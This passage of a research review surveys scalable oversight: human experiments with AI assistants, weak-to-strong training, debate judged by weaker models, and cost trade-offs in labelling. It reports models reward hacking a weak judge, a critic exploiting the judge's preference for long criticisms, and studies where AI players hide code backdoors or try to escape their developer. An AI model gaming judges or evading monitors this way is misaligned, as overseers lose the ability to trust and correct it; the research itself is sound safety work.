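| Four people with assistant, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The best method without a person had the assistant reason through each question 20 times and used a reward model to select the reasoning. People working with the assistant still scored about ten points higher than this method.

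On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it separately whether each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time so that it couldn't stick to its earlier answers. On QuALITY, participants asked it for quotations and looked for them in the story.

The assistant also made people overconfident on MMLU, where average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. The participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% in 84 cases, but it was right in only 81% of them. One participant asked which leadership style got the most work out of a group in a 1939 experiment. The assistant ruled out the laissez-faire style and, after a reset, the authoritarian style. It contradicted itself about which style was the least productive. Despite this, the participant chose "democratic", when the correct answer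 was "authoritarian".

The researchers excluded two of the ten participants from the results because the design requires people who are worse at the task than the model. Working alone, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, well above the model's best result. But excluding them made it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help, and the published averages are based on four people per task.

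Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. This hardly affected their scores, which improved by an average of 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But the feedback showed them which tactics worked, and overseers of a superhuman system would have to learn this without an answer key. Anthropic planned to let people practise on a different task in future work. It did not consider the chat method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

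### Short of time or short of knowledge?

The reading task made people weak judges by limiting their time. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer QuALITY questions after reading the story properly, and one of the excluded participants was apparently a very fast reader. With the assistant, the task took five minutes instead of 15 to 30, and accuracy was 77% instead of 94%. The result is therefore about scarce human feedback, where people can judge correctly but take too long. The experiment used this older problem to simulate the newer one of systems that humans cannot judge.

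The simulation leaves out an important part of the new problem because its participants were short of time rather than skill. They could check whatever the assistant pointed them to, as they did when they searched the story for a quotation. People who lack the skill to judge an answer might find the quotation and still not know whether it supports the answer.

MMLU comes closer, because more time alone would not tell someone what a negative covenant is. But people could do well on it without overseeing anything. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants with the assistant were less likely to be right on MMLU when the conversation went beyond one turn, though harder questions may have led to longer conversations. They suggest that participants may have gained partly by answering the question themselves if they knew the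 answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

A rough calculation shows how well people could score by following that rule. With four options per question, someone who scores 57% might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they instead accept the assistant's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they score 43% + 0.57 × 57%, or about 76%. The participants scored 75%. The calculation generously assumes that people can always tell when they know the answer, and that the assistant does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, five points below the actual score, which would make sense if checking quotations helped.

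If people mostly followed this rule, they were contributing their own answers rather than catching the assistant's mistakes. That contribution shrinks as models learn more, and it disappears once the model knows everything the person does.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They could chat with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose own guess was right for three of the four. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting every guess would have given them 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half did no better overall, but did better on the questions where the model's guess was wrong.

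The participants had spent a median of seven minutes on each question and might have needed more time, so the second experiment allowed more. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. They saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes on each question searching the web without using chatbots, some 1,700 hours in total. The half who also got a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4, scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

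The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants who found support for any one of GPT-4's claims may have taken that as support for its conclusion.

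Neither lack of time nor lack of skill explains this result well. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. So at least some non-experts could find most of the answers in the time available. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer first did harm, but the possibility matters for oversight because reviewers usually start from the system's answer.

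### A weak model in place of the person

Experiments with people are slow, and it is hard to find people who know less than a model but still know enough to judge it. From 2023, researchers increasingly used a weaker AI model in place of the human.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI in three steps. They trained a small model on correct labels to make it the supervisor. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

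PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where "student" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small one, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. This is probably because a large model has already learned a lot about the task from its training text, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. In a variation, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor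 and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Students did worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, those with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. The researchers also had models predict which of several chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task, and rarely more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

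This experiment isolates lack of skill better than the one in 2022, because the small model's labels cost almost nothing. It also shows that extra labels can do harm. Given unlimited labels, the student would learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly, and the recovered share of the gap would fall to zero. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but only someone with the correct answers could have picked that moment. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also attributes the limits to the weak model's quality and to overfitting on its labels.

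Burns and colleagues distinguish their approach from scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervisor. They leave the supervisor as it is and hope the student will generalise beyond it. They also mention a variant in which supervisors label the easy examples reliably and leave the hard ones unlabelled. That would be closer to the robot that saw its rewards in only half the room, since every label would be correct and the missing labels would all belong to one kind of example.

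A small model may also be easier to surpass than a human supervisor. Large models are trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Their training text also includes examples of people doing these tasks well, but it might include no examples of superhuman work.

### Weak judges of debates

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, argued both sides of 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets. The researchers compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help, and with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. In the main comparison, they told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time.

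They also separated two reasons why a judge might need help, missing information and lower ability. In three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and a program checked that their quotations were genuine. One of these was QuALITY, so the judge was like a participant in the 2022 study with no time to look at the story. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. The ninth used images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

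Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except the weakest, although judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate's advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. It was small for GPT-3.5 and not statistically significant for Gemini 1.0 Pro, the two judges that Kenton and colleagues considered most informative. Debate therefore helped more when the judge lacked access to the material than when the judge lacked skill.

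Results changed somewhat with newer models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes human supervision as "scarce, limited, or less capable", which covers both senses of scalable oversight, but its experiment tests only less capable supervision. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model could criticise it. A weaker judge saw the problem and the full solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts over its verdicts when it heard only the proposer defend the solution. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

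| Debater / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

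The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its claims. For instance, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the two pairings without a real gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, this explanation is a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. In the three pairings with a gain, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, and wrong approvals are the errors that training exploits most easily. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening criticism, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

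A weak model may not be a fair substitute for a human judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements on claims about little-known technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is less than eight points above guessing between two options. A single consultant produced no improvement. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65.3%.

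AI judges reacted differently to the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Both started far ahead of the people, so they had less to gain from a debate. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human personas reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Results from one kind of judge are therefore a poor guide to the other, so AI judges alone provide weak evidence about human overseers.

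### Training against a weak judge

None of the models in these debate experiments were learning from the judges' verdicts. A model in training can learn what its judge gets wrong, as the robot hand did in 2017. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

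When the model learned from the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, which closed 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a model trained on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. The researchers consider this more important than the higher peak, because without the true answers nobody would know when to stop training.

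In early runs the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long criticisms, writing longer and longer ones until it won almost every case. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error.

The judge in this experiment voted eight times on each solution, and the model received more labels than any team of people could supply. The unaided judge still became less reliable as the model learned to exploit it.

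### The odds of catching a stronger system

By 2025, some definitions of scalable oversight no longer mentioned people. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call it "the process by which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones". They wanted to quantify how often it succeeds, as regulators do for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models receive Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with separate ratings for each role in each game. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

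P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard 400 points behind has 1 chance in 11 of winning, or about 9%. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The researchers fitted lines that relate this general rating to skill in each role, then estimated how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with a general rating 400 points higher:

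- In debate, where the Guard judges and the debaters are Houdinis, the estimate was 51.7%.
- In Mafia, a party game in which villagers have to work out which player is secretly killing them, it was 13.5%.
- In Backdoor Code, where an auditor looks for a hidden malicious function in a program, it was 10.0%.
- In Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it, it was 9.4%.

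Debate looks far safer than the other games largely because guessing wins more often in it. A judge who tosses a coin wins half the time, barely less than the 51.7% rate for Debate, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins.

The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, as in recursive reward modelling. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, and four steps with a 90% chance each will all succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game, and the percentages above assume that number. Those percentages fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

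These figures come from fitted lines, not from counting wins in games at exactly that gap, and the models were instructed to play a role. The figures also combine different weaknesses in the overseer. The villagers in Mafia lack information that only the killer has, while the code auditor sees the whole program and can fail only for lack of skill. More capable models beat the auditor more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. None of the games measures what an overseer's time costs.

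### A verifier that is only short of time

Recent work on proofs returns to that cost. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) introduces scalable oversight as the question of how a weak verifier can check a more powerful AI system. Its example is a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and lists the laws the company has broken. An expert could check the list by reading the records, so the verifier is weak only in the sense that a full check would be unreasonably expensive for a single training label.

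The method applies to a task made up of many small questions, with a fixed rule for combining their answers into a final result. The verifier must be able to look up each answer or get it from a person. The AI system commits to an answer to every question and to the final result. The rule must also be robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a certain fraction of the answers change. If that fraction is 10% and the system reports a wrong result, more than 10% of its answers must be false. Checking 50 at random would then miss all the false ones at most about once in 200 times.

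A dishonest system might avoid this by adjusting its later answers to fit the earlier questions. The verifier prevents that by saving a copy of the system's state, asking one question, and restoring the copy before asking the next. As long as the system has nowhere else to store notes, it can't remember the previous question or tailor its answers to it. Unlike debate, which needs one of the two debaters to be truthful, this method doesn't require trusting any AI system.

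Guan and colleagues tested it on computations with up to 67 million small questions, each answered by a program that classifies handwritten digits from a few pixels. The verifier looked up a median of about 76 answers. After a one-time preparation step, checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as doing all the work directly.

The proof shows that the result follows from the answers a person would give, but not that those answers are right. If the expert misunderstands a law in the same way on every page, the verifier will confirm the wrong verdict. The robustness condition is also hard to meet for the company's records. If the company broke the law in only one paragraph, changing one answer changes the verdict, so the verifier would have to check nearly every page to be confident of finding the violation.

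## Many cheap labels or a few expensive ones

The company with 500 reviewer hours and 10,000 actions has three minutes to review each one, although its reviewers need two hours to judge one properly. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argues that scalable oversight is mainly about situations like this, where AI systems take many actions and people could eventually understand any one of them but don't have time to investigate them all. People usually illustrate the problem with an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that humans can't understand. Shlegeris accepts that case but considers it less central.

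### A budget for each action

Because developers have to oversee many actions, Shlegeris expects them to set an oversight budget for each one, such as an amount of human labour. This budget determines how subtle a flaw can be before reviewers miss it. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 30% of flaws in three minutes, 60% in half an hour and all of them in two hours. These figures form a trade-off curve between the quality of oversight and the labour it requires. An AI assistant that helped reviewers catch 60% of flaws in three minutes would improve the curve, even if it didn't help reviewers who had two hours. Shlegeris sees this kind of improvement as the point of scalable oversight in the central case.

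Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If judging one action would cost more than the AI project's whole budget, it doesn't matter whether people can't afford to judge it or could never do so. But developers probably won't set a per-action budget nearly that large. He also thinks that much of the risk from AI comes from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the entire project budget on reviewing it, but very plausible that they would miss it in the review it actually gets.

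In this argument, understanding an action means being able to tell how good it is. The discussion under the essay gives the example of an AI system that submits a bug fix. The reviewer needs to know only how well the fix works and whether it adds a vulnerability, not what the best possible fix would be.

Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of labels reviewers can produce within the budget, from latency, the time each label takes to arrive. Hiring twice as many reviewers doubles the company's throughput, but each verdict still takes two hours. High latency can leave agents idle while they wait for permission to do something risky. It also makes training less effective when the agent needs fresh labels, as the Pong agents did.

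### When more time makes a better judge

Shlegeris's central case assumes that people can eventually reach the right verdict. Extra time helps them do so when they know how to check the work but haven't finished. The people who had five minutes for a 5,000-word story only needed to read the rest of it. Extra time can also let judges learn something new. For example, a reviewer might spend a week reading and learn about a type of security hole they had never heard of.

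But more time doesn't always help. Recchia's freelancers researched each question for about 20 minutes and did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every AI answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. They found that taking substantially longer didn't consistently make people more accurate.

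Besides paying for more review time, the company could hire a specialist who already knows about the security hole, so Shlegeris's argument can hold even if the current reviewers would never find the hole. The argument fails if nobody the company could hire or train would recognise the flaw, and it fails in practice if the company doesn't know which specialist it needs.

Some tasks require more expertise than any one specialist has. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose using specialists who can only rule answers out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't a heart disease. For a question with *K* possible answers, the procedure picks one answer at random and asks the specialist in that field whether it is correct. Most of the time the specialist rejects it. If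 an AI system avoids the rejected answer on a share *q* of these questions, its estimated accuracy is

*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected answer 94% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.94 − 2 = 82%. A rejection contains less information than a full label, so for a system that is right 80% of the time, it takes 3.5 rejections to estimate accuracy as precisely as one full label does. The method therefore replaces a lack of qualified judges with a shortage of labels, which money can fix, but only if each option has a specialist who can judge it correctly.

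### What $1,000 buys

How much to spend on each label depends on the kind of mistakes in the cheap ones. Suppose a developer has $1,000 to find out which of two versions of an agent, A or B, is better. Unknown to the developer, B does better on 60% of tasks. Quick reviewers charge $1 to compare them on one task and are right 70% of the time, while experts charge $20 and are right 98% of the time. The developer can buy 1,000 quick labels or 50 expert labels, each on a different task, and will choose the version that wins more comparisons.

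If the mistakes are random, a quick label favours B with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. B should win about 540 of the 1,000 comparisons, and chance typically shifts that number by only 16, so the developer almost always chooses B. An expert label favours B with probability 0.596, so B should win about 30 of the 50 comparisons. Chance typically shifts that number by three or four, so A sometimes comes out ahead.

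Now suppose that version A's work looks better than it is, and every mistake is preferring A when B is better. The quick reviewers then favour B on only 30% of tasks, so the developer almost certainly chooses A. The experts still favour B on 58%. The table gives the chance that the developer chooses the better version, with a coin toss to settle ties.

| Labels | Random mistakes | Mistakes that all favour the worse version |
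|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at $1, 70% accurate | over 99% | about 0% |
| 50 at $20, 98% accurate | 91% | 87% |

The developer could also have five quick reviewers vote on each of 200 tasks. If their mistakes are random, the majority is right 84% of the time, but the developer chooses B only 97% of the time because 200 tasks are a smaller sample. If the mistakes all favour A, voting makes them more consistent without correcting them. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that, with a fixed budget of noisy labels, the best way to identify the better of two binary classifiers (programs that sort items into two categories) is to label more items once each. In simulations, Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) also found that adding items generally helps more than adding raters when the aim is to check whether a model matches the majority view. Capturing the full range of opinion often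 requires more than ten raters per item.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of mistake the quick reviewers make can combine the two kinds of label. In the method of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, a cheap rater scores every item and an expensive rater scores a random share of them. The expensive scores show how far off the cheap ones are on average, and the method corrects the estimate accordingly. The best share to send to the expensive rater is

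*p* = √[(*c* / *C*) × *M* / (*V* − *M*)],

where *c* and *C* are the prices of a cheap and an expensive label, *M* is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and *V* is the variance of the expensive scores. If the experts are treated as always right, *V* is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the example. The quick reviewers are wrong on 30% of tasks, so *M* is 0.30. That is larger than *V*, and in such cases the method recommends buying only expert labels.

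The quick labels are therefore the better purchase only if the developer has good reason to believe their mistakes are random. More accurate quick labels would be useful even without that assurance. If the quick reviewers were right 90% of the time, *p* would be about 19%, and the developer could buy quick labels on about 210 tasks and expert labels on 39 of them. The expected squared error would then be a third lower than with 50 expert labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version that consults the expensive rater more often on items the cheap one is likely to get wrong, which helps when some items are much harder than others. Both versions treat the expensive rating as the truth, so neither can correct a mistake that the experts make too.

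### Mallen and Belrose's three regimes

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the same choice in training. They follow the 2016 definition of scalable oversight and cite Shlegeris for treating it as a matter of quantity. Burns and colleagues had trained strong models only on a weak model's labels, but Mallen and Belrose also allowed spending part of the budget on correct labels.

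The tasks were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer to a science question is right. In most of the experiments, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, supplied weak labels at an assumed price of 10 cents each. The correct answers from the datasets served as high-quality labels at $1 each. Llama-3 8B, which is 16 times as large, was trained first on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones. For each budget, the table shows the best average accuracy on three of the tasks.

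| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes:

- In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, the best plan is to buy only weak labels. The developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training, and weak ones teach more per dollar.
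- In the mixed regime, from about $256 to $512, the developer can afford enough weak labels for the model to learn most of what they can teach. After that, a dollar does more good when it buys a high-quality label.
- In the quality-dominant regime, from about $1,024, the developer can afford enough high-quality labels to train the model almost fully, and should spend nothing or very little on weak ones.

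The shares in the table are percentages of the number of labels, not of the cost. With a budget of $257, weak labels were 90% of the labels but about half of the cost. With a budget of $1,025, they were 30% of the labels and about 4% of the cost.

The researchers also tried buying high-quality labels for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at $1,025 or above. This method also takes longer, because the labellers can't start until that stage has finished.

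These experiments fit the costly-feedback sense of scalable oversight because a correct label could always be bought. Mallen and Belrose have harder cases in mind, such as finding security holes in complex software, where they expect a good label to cost orders of magnitude more than a dollar. They did not test reinforcement learning or tasks where the model writes its own answer, and it is unclear how well the results apply to work that challenges human experts.

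### Why better learners favour costlier labels

Shlegeris had asked for research on how the trade-off changes with model size. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU exam questions. Training on 256 or 1,024 high-quality labels didn't reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but it elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose consider this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI's training procedure may have differed from theirs.

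If larger models do need fewer labels, developers can pay more for each one. A developer with $1,000 can spend $1 per label on a model that needs 1,000 labels, $20 on one that needs 50 and $100 on one that needs ten. Once the model has enough labels to learn the task, buying more adds little, but mistakes in the labels can still teach it the wrong thing, so it makes sense to spend the money on accuracy. Christiano's formula, *N* + 1000*F*, uses a fixed price per label, but here the developer chooses the price.

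Shlegeris suggests that if reinforcement learning also becomes more sample-efficient in large models, the best way to train early transformative models may be with far fewer and far more expensive labels than developers use now. He imagines that researchers could label a couple of actions themselves with difficulty, just as they can write jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), but only slowly. A few excellent labels may still miss whole kinds of situations, as the labels from the left half of the room missed the cacti.

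### Getting more from each comparison

Several later studies suggest that careful selection can matter more than volume. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs of answers to a small initial training set hardly improved its reward models, while adding curated pairs improved them steadily. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the human labels over about nine months. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

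*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends spending more effort on each comparison when human labels are scarce, by having people pick the best of many answers instead of a few. When AI judges make labels cheap, it recommends collecting more comparisons with fewer answers in each. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe then labels the remaining data. Training on the probe's labels worked better than training on 1,000 true labels but not as well as training on 2,500.

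Developers must also divide their budget between example answers and feedback for reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), many splits come within 2% to 10% of the best result, and the range of such splits widens as models grow. A developer can find a good split on a small model and use it for a large one.

Studies disagree about whether it helps to choose which comparisons to label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each prompt. They used disagreement among a hundred reward model variants to pick which pair to label. Christiano and colleagues had used the same approach with three in 2017. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, "positive" and "Neutral" would make a useful pair, but "Positive" and "Positive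 sentiment" would be uninformative. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training on 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion.

Part of the gain came from updating the model as labels arrived, whereas standard training collected every label on the original model's answers. The labels came from a simulator, a larger model trained on real human feedback. It estimated how likely people were to prefer each answer and drew labels at random according to those probabilities. The same simulator judged the results, so the experiment measures how quickly a model learns to produce answers the simulator rates highly. It can't show whether those ratings are systematically wrong.

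*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that its selection method had almost no advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per training cycle. The method did prevent some runs of one small model from losing much of their general ability. The paper tested models with up to seven billion parameters and only one selection method, which chose prompts with unpredictable answers and then the pairs whose estimated rewards differed most. Asghari used a different rule, which may explain some of the disagreement.

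Whether a small set of selected labels is enough also seems to depend on what the labels are used to train. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), language models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed 40,000 selected comparisons to match training on the full dataset. Random selection worked well for them, perhaps because they benefit more from variety. In the 2017 robot and Atari experiments, selecting pairs by disagreement also did not reliably help reward models.

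### Dividing the work between people and AI

Developers can also save human time by having AI systems label the cases that the systems find easy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people.

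On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, however, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people also saw the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. They call their subject "amplified oversight" because "scalable oversight" may also refer to overseeing a large number of inputs.

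Shi and colleagues found this much harder on a wider range of tasks. People were right on 62.5% of items and one of Anthropic's Claude models on 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. Choosing the right source for every item would have raised accuracy to 78%. Across 260 combinations of dataset and method, real selection rules averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. The model's stated confidence didn't predict its mistakes well enough. When people saw three candidate answers from the model, their accuracy on the questions it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which made them less useful for correcting it.

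*CropReward* (2026) describes a more cautious way of choosing between the cropped photographs in each of 106,995 pairs. Five AI models voted on each pair, and their level of agreement determined how many people assessed it, but people always supplied the final label. If fewer people assessed a pair when the models agreed, though, the pairs that all five models got wrong would have had the fewest people checking them.

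These methods still need people, or labels known to be correct, to show where the cheap judge is wrong. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or only labels from easier tasks, and are meant for tasks humans cannot supervise. No method performed reliably well on all three of the realistic difficulties they set up.

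## Machine-checked proofs and unread code in 2026

By late 2026, scarce review time and weak human judgement were causing problems separately. In mathematics, AI systems proved theorems with arguments that hardly anyone understood, but a computer could check them easily. In software, engineers could understand much of the code that AI systems wrote but did not have time to read it all.

### A proof its own field could not read

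On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-written mathematical results, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as Max Cut, where the aim is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split takes too long for large networks, but a known method always gets within about 12% of it. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even a slightly better split is NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast method can do it.

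A day later, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The proof came with a certificate from the proof checker Lean, he wrote, but humans appeared to have understood almost none of the 372 results so far. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She told him the paper was impossible to read without AI help. It relied on a strange new recursive construction and on earlier work, without explaining how it got round known impossibility results. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper.

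### What Lean settles

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps, regardless of how strange the ideas are or who wrote them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a general form of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line every five seconds would need about 24,000 hours, or twelve working years, to finish.

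The check covers only the theorem as written in Lean. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. Someone who forgot this could try to state a theorem about ordinary subtraction and get a valid proof of something else. A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and decide whether it matches what they meant.

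This can take far less work than reading the proof. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes what it involved for a result OpenAI released on 24 November. The obvious way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 operations, and by 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2. OpenAI's 111-page paper proves that it is 9/4.

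The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether the items in a list are all different. The compression would eventually make these networks smaller than another new theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. Judging this argument takes an expert in algebraic complexity and a lot of time.

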